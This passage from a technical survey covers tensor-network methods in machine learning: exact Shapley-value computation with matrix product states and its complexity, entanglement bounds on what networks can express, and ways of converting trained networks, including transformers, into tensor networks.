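For $f=x_1x_2$ with independent fair bits and the input $(1,1)$, the average output is $\tfrac14$ when neither bit is fixed, $\tfrac12$ when one is fixed at 1, and 1 when both are. Fixing bit 1 raises the average by $\tfrac14$ if it is fixed first and by $\tfrac12$ if it is fixed second. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, $\tfrac38$, and bit 2 has the same value by symmetry. The two Shapley values sum to $\tfrac34$, the amount by which the output exceeds its mean.

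Shapley values always add up in this way. They also give interchangeable inputs equal values and give zero to an input that never changes any coalition's value. The Shapley values for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's Shapley values. No other method meets all four conditions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes the Shapley value as the de facto standard for attribution.

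### Why practice relies on sampling

The formula sums over $2^N$ coalitions, and *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) explains why a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. The SHAP values add up to $f(x)$ minus the mean output, so anyone who can compute them can subtract their sum from $f(x)$ to get the mean. If $f$ returns 0 or 1 and the inputs are fair bits, multiplying the mean by $2^N$ gives the number of inputs for which $f$ returns 1. Counting problems of this kind are often #P-hard, which makes them at least as hard as every problem in NP, a class that includes most well-known puzzles with no known fast algorithm.

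Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the mean is #P-hard to compute even for logistic regression, which amounts to a single neuron with a smooth, S-shaped activation function. Larger networks of such neurons include this case, so their exact Shapley values are hard to compute too. Conversely, when the inputs are independent, one can recover the Shapley values by computing the mean under several input probabilities and solving a system of linear equations. Shapley values are therefore easy to compute for models whose mean is easy to compute, and an MPS computes means well.

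For other models, tools such as KernelSHAP evaluate a sample of the coalitions. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this scales better but has no formal guarantees. Some other sampling methods have probabilistic error bounds.

### Every Shapley value from one contraction

Later the same year, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, wrote the whole calculation as a tensor network. They describe a coalition by $N$ membership bits, with $s_j=1$ if input $j$ belongs to it. The coalition values then form a table $v(s)$ with $2^N$ entries. So do the weights, and

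$$\phi_i=\sum_s w_i(s)\,v(s).$$

The weight $w_i(s)$ is positive for coalitions that contain $i$ and negative for the rest. In the two-bit example, with rows for $s_1$ and columns for $s_2$, the tables for the first input are

$$w_1=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives $-\tfrac18-\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac12=\tfrac38$.

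With many inputs, neither table fits in memory, so both need a compact form. The weights have one because they depend only on the size of the coalition and on whether $i$ is in it. A chain can count the members from left to right, much as the parity chain kept a running tally. It also carries the label $i$ so that it can set the sign at position $i$. The count and the label take about $N$ values each, and a bond dimension of $N^2$ is enough to hold the weights for all $N$ inputs at once.

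The coalition values come from two further tensor networks, one for the model and one for the distribution $P$. At each position, a small tensor connects them. It passes the model the example's value if the membership bit is 1, or a value drawn from $P$ if the bit is 0. Contracting the networks then sums over all possible draws.

In our example, the model $x_1x_2$ has the vector $(0,1)$ at each position and the fair coin has $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. When the membership bit is 0, the router contracts the two vectors to give $\tfrac12$. When the bit is 1, the router selects the model's entry for an input of 1, which is 1. Each position therefore contributes the vector $(\tfrac12,1)$, and the outer product of two such vectors is the table $v$ above.

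If the model and the distribution are both MPSs, with bond dimensions $\chi_M$ and $\chi_P$, their tensors combine position by position into a single chain of bond dimension at most $N^2\chi_M\chi_P$. For twenty-bit parity with fair bits, this bound is $400\times2\times1=800$, while evaluating the formula directly would require about a million coalition values, each an average over many inputs.

Marzouk and colleagues ran no experiments, but a related method shows that exact values can be practical on a large scale. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, treat the case where $v(S)$ is a product of one factor $u_j$ for each member of the coalition, so that the table $v$ has bond dimension 1. They replace the count of members with an integral:

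$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}(1-t+tu_j)\,dt.$$

The integrand is a polynomial in $t$, so a weighted sum of its values at about $N/2$ well-chosen points gives the integral exactly, apart from rounding. In our example $v(S)=\tfrac14\cdot2^{|S|}$, and the formula gives $\tfrac14\int_0^1(1+t)\,dt=\tfrac38$ again. On a survival analysis problem with 396,065 inputs, one exact explanation took about five minutes on a graphics processor. An explanation with an error guaranteed to be at most one millionth took 0.36 seconds. The method also works for weighted sums of products (the CP format).

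### Which models qualify

For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, exact Shapley values are #P-hard. Marzouk and colleagues prove this by turning any logical formula into a grid of tensors, whose Shapley values would reveal how many solutions the formula has. (Contracting arbitrary networks is hard for the same kind of reason.)

When the model and the distribution are both MPSs, the problem is in the class NC², so with a polynomial number of processors, the running time grows only as the square of the logarithm of the problem's size. The processors multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, repeating until one matrix remains. A chain of 1,024 matrices therefore takes ten rounds. The total work is still polynomial and can be large.

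Several familiar models inherit this result because they convert cheaply into MPSs:

- **Decision trees.** Each path from the root to a leaf is a list of conditions on the inputs. The bond index has one value per path, and the tensor at each position passes that value on only if the input meets the path's condition there. Exactly one path fits any input, so adding up the paths gives the tree's output.
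- **Tree ensembles.** If the ensemble's output is a weighted sum of its trees, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Linear recurrent networks.** On sequences of a fixed length, these are chains with the same tensor at every position. The film-review classifier is one of them, apart from its final step.

The distribution can be any MPS with non-negative entries that sum to one. This covers independent inputs, the training data, hidden Markov models and Born machines, so the values drawn to replace inputs can reflect complicated dependencies among those inputs.

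However, whether exact computation is tractable depends on the details of the definition. In their earlier paper, Marzouk and colleagues showed that exact SHAP values are intractable for tree ensembles that classify by vote, because the output is no longer a sum over the trees. They also consider conditional SHAP, which draws the missing inputs from their distribution given the known ones. This version is NP-hard to compute even for a single decision tree when the training data is used as the distribution.

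### Binarized neural networks

In a binarized neural network, all weights and activations are $-1$ or $+1$. A neuron compares its inputs with its weights and turns on if at least $R$ of them agree. This is a counting task, so a chain with $R+1$ bond values can do it. Marzouk and colleagues use such chains to convert an entire network into an MPS and find that the cost depends on its shape:

| What stays constant | Exact Shapley values |
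|---|---|
| Depth | #P-hard, even with one hidden layer |
| Width | Polynomial time, but the exponent can grow with the width |
| Width and the threshold $R$ | Polynomial time with a fixed exponent |

The hardness result for one hidden layer comes from encoding logical formulas as networks. A formula such as "($x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$) and (…) and …" becomes a network with one hidden neuron per clause and an output neuron that turns on when all the clauses hold. The number of solutions can be computed from the network's mean output. The network is shallow, but it gets wider as the formula gains clauses.

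In a narrow network, one chain can run the counters of all $W$ neurons in the first hidden layer together, using about $(R+1)^W$ bond values. At the end of the chain, the counters show which of these neurons are on, and a lookup table with $2^W$ entries gives the network's final output. Depth does little harm because extra layers only make the table slower to fill in. The threshold must also be small. Otherwise it can be as large as the number of inputs, and the bond dimension then grows like $N^W$.

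With three neurons per layer and $R=5$, the bond dimension is 216 for any number of inputs, but with a hundred neurons per layer it is about $10^{78}$. Width is therefore the bottleneck, and the networks that the result makes tractable are much narrower than those in practical use.

### Exact values for a stand-in

One can also fit a tensor network to an ordinary network and explain the copy. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) does this with small tree tensor networks, each fitted to the original model's behaviour around one example. If the copy's coalition values are all within $\varepsilon$ of the original's, its Shapley values are within $2\varepsilon$. Confirming that $\varepsilon$ is small would generally require evaluating the original model on every coalition, which the method is meant to avoid.

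They tested the copies on networks small enough for exhaustive search. On a diabetes dataset, the single-input values had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the true ones, where 1 means perfect agreement up to scale. The similarity fell to 0.64 for interactions between pairs of inputs and to 0.14 for triples. Sampling with 1,000 queries was about as inaccurate on pairs and triples, and much slower. The copies can stand in for the original network when computing single-input scores, but the exact interaction values computed from a copy are a poor guide to the original's.

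It is not yet known how large a tensor-network copy of a language model would need to be. In *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, Katar (2026) proves that the smallest bond dimension of the table $v$ at a cut differs by at most two from the number of independent interaction patterns that cross the cut. Katar also computed the full table for six language models on 24 sentences of twelve words, with 4,096 coalitions per sentence. The bond dimensions needed for a close approximation were moderate, and they were smaller with the words in their natural order than in random orders. These results are encouraging, but twelve-word sentences are short enough that the full table can be computed by brute force.

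### What an exact attribution leaves open

Models that compute different functions can have the same Shapley values. Suppose one model outputs the parity of twenty bits (1 for even, 0 for odd) and another outputs their average. When every bit is 1, both models output 1. Both also have a mean output of $\tfrac12$ over fair bits, and every bit has a Shapley value of exactly $\tfrac1{40}$ in both, even though flipping one bit lowers the parity model's output to 0 and the averaging model's only to 0.95. The standard Shapley interaction index does distinguish them, since it is $\tfrac1{38}$ for each pair of bits in the parity model and zero in the averaging model. But no score computed from the value function $v$ can distinguish the running tally from the product of signs, because both compute parity and so have the same $v$.

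Exact Shapley values can also conflict with a logical notion of relevance. If $f$ is "$x_1$ or $x_2$", with fair bits and the input $(1,0)$, the first bit determines the output on its own, but the second still gets a Shapley value of $-\tfrac18$. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues from conflicts of this kind that the values can mislead people about which inputs matter, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading cases exist for Boolean functions with any number of variables. Whether $-\tfrac18$ is a mistake depends on the question being asked, because a 0 in the second position does make an output of 1 less likely when the first bit is unknown.

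The choice of distribution matters just as much. Suppose the two bits in $f=x_1x_2$ are still fair but always equal. The mean output is now $\tfrac12$, and each bit's value drops from $\tfrac38$ to $\tfrac14$, although neither the model nor the input has changed. The calculation also runs the model on $(1,0)$, which never occurs in the data. Conditional SHAP avoids such inputs but can give credit to a variable the model ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example with $f=x_1$, where $x_2$ gets credit only because it is correlated with $x_1$.

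The best reply starts from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which argues that the right version depends on whether one wants to learn about the model or the data. On this view, a Shapley value describes a precise aspect of behaviour, and whoever reports it should state the distribution. With an MPS, a sceptic can repeat the calculation under other distributions and see which scores change, knowing that the changes are not sampling error. Exact values also help critics. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* points out that earlier work nearly always used approximations, so nobody had rigorously tested whether the values themselves were adequate.

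This reply works for questions about behaviour, but the scores still don't explain the model's mechanism, and Marzouk and colleagues don't claim they do. They acknowledge the criticisms of SHAP and say they aim to analyse the complexity of a widely used method.

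## What does entanglement say about what a network can represent?

Shapley values describe how a trained model behaves on a particular input. Singular values can instead show which functions a network of a given size and shape can compute with some choice of weights. For networks made only of products and sums, exact theorems explain why depth helps and give the width each layer needs, but not all of these theorems hold for ReLU networks.

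### The rank and entropy of a function

A function of discrete inputs can be written as a table. For any split of the inputs into two groups, $A$ and $B$, an SVD of this table gives the function's rank and entanglement entropy across the split. The rank is the smallest number of products $g(x_A)\,h(x_B)$ that add up to the function.

The equality table from earlier is 1 when the last ten of twenty bits repeat the first ten. Splitting it in the middle gives the identity matrix of size 1,024. All the singular values are 1, so the rank is 1,024 and the entropy is $\log_2 1024=10$ bits, the largest possible for this split. Anyone who reads the first half and must later check the second has to remember all ten bits. Truncation doesn't help, because all the terms have equal weight, and keeping 512 of them loses half the sum of squared singular values.

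A function can also have high rank but low entropy. Suppose we read the two halves as whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1,023, and let $f=\max(0,a-b)$. The rank is 1,023, almost as high as before, so an exact description needs 1,023 terms across the middle. But the entropy is only about 0.2 bits, because the largest singular value accounts for 97% of the summed squares. The top three account for more than 99.8%, so three terms are enough for a good approximation.

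### Input order and network shape

In the equality table, the rank across any split is $2^k$, where $k$ is the number of bits that the split separates from their copies. With the bits in their natural order, the middle cut separates all ten pairs, so an exact MPS stores about 2.8 million numbers, more than the 1,048,576 entries of the table itself. If each bit sits next to its copy, no cut along the chain separates more than one pair, so an exact MPS needs only 80 numbers.

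For images, a good order may not exist. Valverde and colleagues note that flattening an image into a vector keeps neighbours within a row together but separates neighbours in adjacent rows. For example, a function of a 28-by-28 black-and-white image might equal 1 when every column has a single colour. A chain that runs row by row has only one bond between adjacent rows, and for this function that bond needs dimension $2^{28}$, about 268 million. Running the chain column by column would fix this but cause the same problem for a function that compares pixels within rows.

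A projected entangled pair state (PEPS), a grid of tensors each joined to its four neighbours, handles both directions. A cut between two rows now crosses 28 bonds, so giving each bond a dimension of 2 yields the required total of $2^{28}$. However, a grid has loops, which generally make exact contraction intractable. Valverde and colleagues associate PEPS with images, trees with hierarchical data and closed rings with periodic data.

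### Why depth helps

Convolutional networks process an image as a set of patches, apply the same weights to each patch, and then pool, which means merging the results from neighbouring positions. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2015), pooling multiplies the results together, and after an initial layer there are no activation functions. The initial layer applies $M$ functions $f_1,\ldots,f_M$ to each of the $N$ patches. These can be ordinary neurons. The score for a label is then

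$$h(x_1,\ldots,x_N)=\sum_{d_1,\ldots,d_N}\mathcal A_{d_1\cdots d_N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} f_{d_i}(x_i),$$

which has the same form as the score of an MPS image classifier, with the $f_d$ in place of the cosine and sine. The architecture determines how the network stores $\mathcal A$.

A shallow network has one hidden layer, with $Z$ channels (numbers computed at each position), and multiplies all positions together at once. This is a CP decomposition with $Z$ terms. A deep network merges two positions at a time over $\log_2 N$ layers. At each merge it combines the channels $x_\alpha$ and $y_\alpha$ of the two branches into

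$$z_\gamma=\sum_\alpha a_{\gamma\alpha}\,x_\alpha y_\alpha .$$

This is a binary tree network whose branching tensor $B_{\alpha\beta\gamma}$ is zero unless $\alpha=\beta$.

Let $r$ be the smaller of $M$ and the number of channels in the deep network's first hidden layer. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for almost all weights of the deep network, a shallow network needs at least $r^{N/2}$ channels to compute the same function, or even to approximate it arbitrarily well. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights, so the probability of picking one at random is zero.

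The proof splits the patches into odd and even positions. Each CP term is a product across this split, so a shallow network has rank at most $Z$. In the deep network, the split separates the two members of every neighbouring pair. Each pair contributes a matrix of rank $r$, and these ranks multiply to give $r^{N/2}$. For example, the equality table with each bit next to its copy has ten pairs of rank 2, so its rank is $2^{10}$. A CP decomposition therefore needs 1,024 terms, while a tree needs a bond dimension of only 2.

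Parity is one of the exceptions. A tree with two channels computes it, but so does a CP decomposition with two terms. Training doesn't draw weights at random, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained network uses its depth. The theorem also doesn't rule out a small shallow network that approximates the deep one. For example, the function $\max(0,a-b)$ has high rank, but a small shallow network can approximate it with little error.

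### How wide each layer must be

The number of channels in a layer is the bond dimension at that level of the tree. In *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement*, Levine, Yakira and colleagues (2017) used this to bound the rank across any split of the inputs into groups $A$ and $B$. If cutting a set of bonds disconnects $A$ from $B$, the rank can't exceed the product of those bonds' dimensions, so the smallest such product gives the tightest bound. They also proved that almost all choices of weights reach this bound when the channel numbers are all powers of the same integer.

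A network with 16 patches in a row has four channels at every level, including the initial layer. Cutting one bond near the top separates the left half from the right, so the rank for that split is at most 4. Separating odd from even positions requires cutting a bond in each of the eight neighbouring pairs, and the rank reaches $4^8=65{,}536$. The network can therefore express very complicated relations between neighbours but only simple ones between the two halves. The resulting rule of thumb is to put more channels in the early layers when the relevant patterns are small, and more in the late layers when they are large.

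Levine and colleagues tested the rule on ordinary convolutional networks with ReLU and max pooling. They placed handwritten digits at random positions in images of 64 by 64 pixels, shrinking the digits to 8 by 8 for one task and enlarging them to 32 by 32 for the other. They compared two networks with equal numbers of parameters, one wide in its early layers and one wide in its late layers. The network with wide early layers did better on small digits and the one with wide late layers did better on large digits, though the gap narrowed as both networks grew. The rule was therefore useful beyond the networks for which they had proved it, at least when the networks had few channels.

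### Networks that reuse information

In a tree, each intermediate vector feeds into only one later tensor. Practical convolutional networks use overlapping windows, so the same vector feeds into several. A tensor network can't copy a vector in this way, because contraction is linear in each input whereas copying turns $x$ into $x\circ x$, and doubling $x$ quadruples the result. Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures*, got around this by feeding in the original input many times, once for each path through the network. (Stacked bilinear layers unfold into trees with repeated weights in a similar way, as Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) show in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*.)

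Reuse greatly increases the entropy that a network can support. Without overlaps, the entropy between a square region of side $\alpha$ and the rest of the image can grow only with the region's perimeter. With $L$ layers of overlapping windows of width $K$, the maximum is at least of order

$$\min(\alpha^2,\ LK\alpha).$$

The entanglement therefore grows with the area of the region as long as the region's side length $\alpha$ is below $LK$, the number of layers times the window width. For 20 layers and windows of width 5, this covers regions of up to 100 by 100 pixels. A chain or tree tensor network that represents such a network exactly could need a bond dimension that is exponential in the number of pixels.

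Recurrent networks show a milder version of the same effect. A single-layer recurrent network with product updates is an MPS, and its entropy stays bounded however long the sequence is. With several layers, each hidden vector feeds into both the next layer and the next time step, and the maximum entropy grows at least logarithmically with sequence length.

These are maxima over all possible weights. A particular trained network may have far lower entropy, and nobody can tell from its architecture alone.

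### What carries over to ReLU

With ReLU, a network's width no longer limits its rank. The function $\max(0,a-b)$ from earlier is a single ReLU neuron acting on twenty bits, with weights 512, 256 and so on down to 1 for the first ten bits and the negatives of those weights for the last ten. The neuron passes on only one number, but the function's rank across the middle is 1,023. In a network of products and sums, the rank could be at most 1 if the two halves were connected only by a bond carrying one number.

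Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, worked out what remains of the depth theorem. They tabulated each network's outputs on a grid of possible patches and replaced the product $ab$ in the decompositions with $\max(a,b,0)$, which is what ReLU followed by max pooling computes. Their results depend on the type of pooling:

| | Products, no activation | ReLU, max pooling | ReLU, average pooling |
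|---|---|---|---|
| Can match any table, given enough channels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights for which depth saves exponentially many channels | Almost all | Some, but not almost all | Not applicable |

Average pooling fails because a shallow network then computes one function of the odd patches plus another of the even patches. Such a sum has rank at most 2, however many channels there are. Deeper networks have a higher limit but still can't reach full rank.

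With max pooling, some deep networks need a shallow counterpart with at least $\frac{2}{MN}r^{N/2}$ channels, which is still exponential in $N$. But for a set of weights with positive volume, a shallow network with one channel is enough. In simulations with eight patches, high ranks became more common as the deep network got wider. Cohen and Shashua argue, but don't prove, that the share of high ranks tends to 100%.

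They also conjectured that product-based networks would outperform ReLU networks once people learned to train them well. The theorems support only part of this, because being able to represent more functions is of little use if training can't find the good ones, and extra capacity can also lead to overfitting.

### How much entanglement do images need?

Physicists can rely on the area law, but the evidence that it holds for images is mixed. In *Entanglement and tensor networks for supervised image classification*, Martyn, Vidal and colleagues (2020) first encoded each training image of a handwritten 3 as an outer product of pixel vectors, added these tensors up and computed the singular values between the top and bottom halves. The rank was about equal to the number of images, and the singular values were nearly equal to one another, so truncation would have caused a large error. This is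 largely because the encoding gives black and white pixels perpendicular vectors, which makes two images perpendicular even if they differ only in one pixel that is black in one and white in the other.

A classifier, however, doesn't have to reproduce the images. Martyn and colleagues also trained classifiers whose tensors had no entanglement between separate blocks of pixels. The score for a label is then a product of one factor per block, so its logarithm is a sum of independent contributions. With single pixels as blocks, accuracy on MNIST was 93.1% on the training images and 91.1% on the test images. Blocks of 2 by 2 pixels raised these figures to 99.97% and 94.7%.

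Short-range entanglement is therefore enough to fit the training set almost perfectly. The best test accuracy of any version was 96.2%, compared with about 99% for the MPS classifier. Martyn and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting and hope better training would close it. But classifying the remaining images correctly may also require relating distant parts of the image, and their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

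Modelling the images themselves is more demanding, and the relevant quantity is the mutual information between parts of the data. In a Born machine, the mutual information across a cut can't exceed the entanglement entropy, which can't exceed $\log_2\chi$ for an MPS of bond dimension $\chi$. *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning* (2021) reports that mutual information grows with the boundary of a region, and concludes that PEPS would suit images especially well. *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data* (2021) reports that it grows faster than an area law in natural data, and proposes looking beyond chains, trees and PEPS. The two papers differ on whether a grid such as PEPS is enough, but neither supports using a chain such as an MPS for large images.

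### Why long texts strain a chain

A chain seems a more natural fit for text, which comes in a fixed order. But a passage can depend on something mentioned many pages earlier, and each bond in between has to carry all the information kept from those pages. A bond dimension of 1,000 allows just under ten bits, which is only enough to identify one name out of a thousand. Two such names, if independent, would take a bond dimension of a million.

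A Born machine with the same tensor at every position also has trouble representing correlations between individual words or letters that decay slowly with distance. To relate two symbols $d$ positions apart, we sum over everything between them, which means multiplying by the same $\chi^2\times\chi^2$ matrix about $d$ times. If we scale this matrix so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, an eigenvalue $\mu$ contributes a term proportional to $\mu^d$. For $\mu=0.9$, this term falls to 0.35 after ten positions and to less than 0.00003 after a hundred. A correlation that falls as $1/d$ would still be 0.01 after a hundred positions.

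Correlations in real text appear to follow the slower pattern. Levine and colleagues cite Lin and Tegmark, who found that mutual information in English Wikipedia falls as a power of distance. An MPS can approximate a power law over a limited range by combining several eigenvalues, and a larger bond dimension extends that range. Eigenvalues of magnitude 1 also allow some correlations to persist at any distance. But at a fixed bond dimension, no choice of tensor gives a power law at all distances.

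How much this matters depends on the task. The film-review classifier needed at most about 2.5 bits of entropy between the halves of a review, because it only had to carry forward whether the opinion so far was good or bad. A model that predicts the next word needs much more entropy.

### Different functions with the same entropies

The entropies at every cut along a chain don't uniquely determine the function. Compare twenty-bit parity with a table that is 1 when the first and last of twenty bits are equal and 0 otherwise. At each of the nineteen cuts, both tables have two equal singular values and an entropy of exactly one bit, even though parity depends on every bit and the other table depends on only two. Other splits can distinguish them. For example, separating the tenth bit from the rest gives one bit of entropy for parity and none for the other table.

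Entropies are more useful for ruling out explanations. Martyn and colleagues had guessed that Stoudenmire and Schwab's classifier learns something close to the sum of the training images for each digit. With about 6,000 images per digit, an MPS would need a bond dimension of around 6,000 to store that sum, but the classifier worked with 120. They could therefore reject the guess without examining the trained tensors, though they did not find out what the classifier had learned instead.

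## Can an ordinary trained network be turned into a tensor network?

Most networks in use are not tensor networks, so the exact sums and entropies of the previous sections don't apply to them directly. One response is to convert a trained network. An exact conversion exists for binarized networks, but it is practical only when they are very narrow. Other conversions give up something, and they differ in what the result describes:

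| Conversion | What it uses from the original | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Factorise each weight matrix | Weights and activation functions | The original network, or an approximation if one truncates |
| Fit an MPS to the outputs | Outputs on chosen inputs | An approximation to the network's behaviour |
| Freeze the input-dependent parts | Weights and one run | The original network on one input only |
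| Fit a polynomial to a layer | Weights and assumed input statistics | An approximation on inputs of the assumed kind |
| Fine-tune the activation functions away | Weights as a starting point | A new network |

### Factorising the weight matrices

We can factorise a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix by writing its row and column numbers in binary and pairing their bits in order. The matrix becomes a tensor with ten indices of four values each, and repeated SVDs split it into a chain of tensors, which physicists call a matrix product operator. The layer computes exactly what it did before if we keep every non-zero singular value, but we can save parameters by dropping the small ones and accepting an approximation. Valverde and colleagues note that truncating each bond optimally in turn need not give the best chain overall, and that sweeping back and forth along the chain can improve it.

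The bond dimensions have little to do with the matrix's ordinary rank. The identity matrix (the equality table from earlier) has full rank, but it needs a bond dimension of only 1 when the bits are paired up. An outer product of two random vectors has rank 1, yet the middle bond of its chain generally needs the maximum dimension of 1,024.

People mostly use factorisation for compression. Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, argue that it could also help people understand networks. Suppose a matrix splits into two small tensors $a$ and $b$, and we arrange the input vector as a table $x_{i_1i_2}$. Contracting with $a$ first gives

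$$h_{j_1\chi i_2}=\sum_{i_1}a_{i_1j_1\chi}\,x_{i_1i_2},$$

and contracting $h$ with $b$ over $\chi$ and $i_2$ gives the output. The small tensors act like a stack of sparse linear layers, and the bond index $\chi$ labels some of the values that pass between them. An unfactorised layer has no such intermediate values. Hamreras and colleagues expect them to develop representations relevant to the task, which would show in finer steps how a layer builds its output. They also suggest factorising sparse autoencoders, to see how these separate several features that share one neuron.

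The paper reports no experiments that test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Contracting with $b$ first gives different intermediate values, and a change of gauge mixes the values of $\chi$, but neither changes the output. Hamreras and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of freedom and propose studying how the features change from one version to another. Still, a researcher who found a meaningful pattern in one version would need a reason to prefer that version. If the factorisation comes after training, the original network also never computed $h$, so a pattern in $h$ may only describe how the factorised copy carries out a multiplication.

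Hamreras and colleagues also propose measuring entropies of the weight matrices. These entropies don't depend on the gauge, but they do depend on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary in most hidden layers. For example, if the weights between two hidden layers form an identity matrix, shuffling the neurons of one layer turns it into a random permutation matrix. The bond dimension then typically rises from 1 to several hundred, although the network still computes the same function.

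A related approach stacks several matrices into one tensor before decomposing it. Tarasov and colleagues describe stacked attention matrices and collections of layers as naturally higher-order objects. But a stack need not be a tensor that the network uses as such. Many recent language models have gated layers, which compute

$$(Wx)\odot\sigma(Vx)$$

and then multiply the result by a third matrix. We can stack $W$ and $V$ into an array with three indices and compress them together. The network, however, never sums over the index that tells $W$ from $V$. It applies the activation function to $Vx$ only and then multiplies the two vectors element by element. The stack is a way of storing the weights, and its factors need not match any step of the computation.

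### Fitting an MPS to the network's outputs

Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García (2025), in *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability*, argue that factorising layer by layer makes a network neither more private nor more interpretable. They want a single tensor network for the entire function, with no activation functions in the way. Their algorithm, TT-RSS, treats the network as a black box and builds an MPS from its outputs:

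1. Choose $N$ sample inputs, called pivots, for instance from the training data.
2. At each position, combine the beginning of every pivot with every possible value at that position and the ending of every pivot. Run the network on all the combinations and put the outputs in a table. With $d$ values per position, this takes at most $N^2d$ runs.
3. Mix the table's columns with a random orthogonal matrix, then use an SVD to reduce them to a chosen number, which becomes the bond dimension.
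4. Find the small tensor at each position by solving linear equations, in the least-squares sense, that link its table to the one before.

The method relies on the fact that a few well-chosen rows and columns determine a matrix of low rank. For twenty-bit parity, two pivots are enough if one is the string of all 0s and the other has a 1 at each end and 0s elsewhere. Wherever we cut these strings, their beginnings differ in parity and so do their endings, so the selected rows and columns each include both an even and an odd case. The algorithm then recovers all 1,048,576 entries from 152 evaluations. If the second pivot were 1100…0, the two beginnings would have the same parity at every cut except the first, and the reconstruction would fail.

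Pareja Monturiol and colleagues saw a similar pattern with random chains of bond dimension 10. With 20 random pivots, some runs recovered the chain up to rounding error, while others were off by roughly 10%. With 35 pivots, the typical run was exact for chains of 100 and 200 positions.

Trained neural networks were harder to convert. The test networks had two hidden layers, of 500 and 200 neurons, and the MPS had bond dimension 10. On images of bars or stripes, an MPS built from 100 pivots disagreed with the network's classification on only 0.5% of test images when the images were 12 by 12 pixels, but on 15.1% when they were 20 by 20. On 12-by-12 handwritten digits, it disagreed on 20.7%, for a network that was 98% accurate.

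Numerical error can be misleading here. For the digits, the error in the outputs was 5.5 times as large as the outputs. Cross interpolation, a rival method that searches for good pivots instead of taking them from the data, had a smaller error of 1.2 times the outputs, but its classifications differed from the network's on 84.1% of images. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues suggest that its outputs were close to zero everywhere, which would keep the numerical error near 1 but make the classifications useless.

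They aim for a good model of the data rather than a perfect copy of the neural network, which they use as a guide. By that standard, an MPS can succeed while differing from the network. For someone who wants to explain the network, disagreement on one digit in five is a serious failure. Even perfect agreement would show only that the MPS is faithful to the network's behaviour, because the algorithm never uses the network's internals.

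### Does the conversion protect privacy?

The privacy argument starts with the traces of data that training can leave in a network's parameters. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish male from female voices, on recordings in which either English or Canadian accents were the majority. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the majority accent from a network's parameters. Its predictions were almost always correct, even when the split was only 60 to 40.

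They converted the networks using only the networks' classifications of chosen inputs. The conversion lowered accuracy from about 82% to between 70% and 75%, and ten passes of training on a small dataset then raised it to between 78% and 80%. Strictly speaking, the retrained MPS is a new model. Finally, they scrambled the gauge with random orthogonal matrices, after which an attack on the parameters did no better than guessing.

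The protection covers only the parameters. The accent also affected how the models classified voices, so an attacker could still learn something from the outputs, which scrambling did not change. An attacker with the scrambled tensors could also put them in canonical form. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues found that canonical tensors still contain whatever traces are present in the outputs. The chance-level result therefore applies to a simple attack on the raw parameters, and they regard their attacks as a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

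Their demonstration of interpretability uses a quantum state instead of a trained network. They queried the AKLT state, a well-known state of a chain of spins, as a black box, recovered its exact MPS and used the tensors to calculate a number that identifies its phase of matter. This is an advantage over a black box, but the AKLT state was already known to have a small exact MPS. A trained classifier may not have one, and nobody has identified an equivalent of the phase to look for.

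### Freezing the network on one input

For a single input, we can write a transformer exactly as a linear map. Its non-linear parts are the attention weights, the activation functions and the normalisation steps, which rescale each token's vector. For that input, each of these amounts to multiplying by particular numbers. If we record the numbers and hold them fixed, every remaining step is linear, apart from added constants.

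An attention layer usually has several heads, which carry out the attention calculation in parallel with their own matrices. Let $x_{jb}$ be component $b$ of token $j$'s vector, $\alpha^h_{ij}$ the frozen attention weights of head $h$, and $M^h$ the product of the matrices that compute the head's values and write its result to the residual stream. The layer's output is

$$y_{ia}=\sum_{j,b}\Big(\sum_h\alpha^h_{ij}M^h_{ab}\Big)x_{jb}.$$

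The expression in brackets is a tensor with four indices, two for tokens and two for components. The other layers become linear maps too, and composing them all gives one four-index tensor for the whole transformer. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 components, this tensor would have about 4.2 trillion entries, but one can contract parts of it without storing all of it.

This tensor is built from the original network's weights and reproduces its output on the chosen input. That match is a weak test, because infinitely many linear maps give the same output on a single input. The tensor also doesn't predict how the output changes when the input does. Suppose there are two tokens, the numbers $x_1=0$ and $x_2=\ln 3\approx1.10$, and each serves as its own score and value. Softmax gives them weights of $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, so the output is 0.82. The frozen map's coefficient for $x_2$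 is 0.75, but slightly increasing $x_2$ in the original network raises the output at a rate of 0.96, because it also increases the second token's weight.

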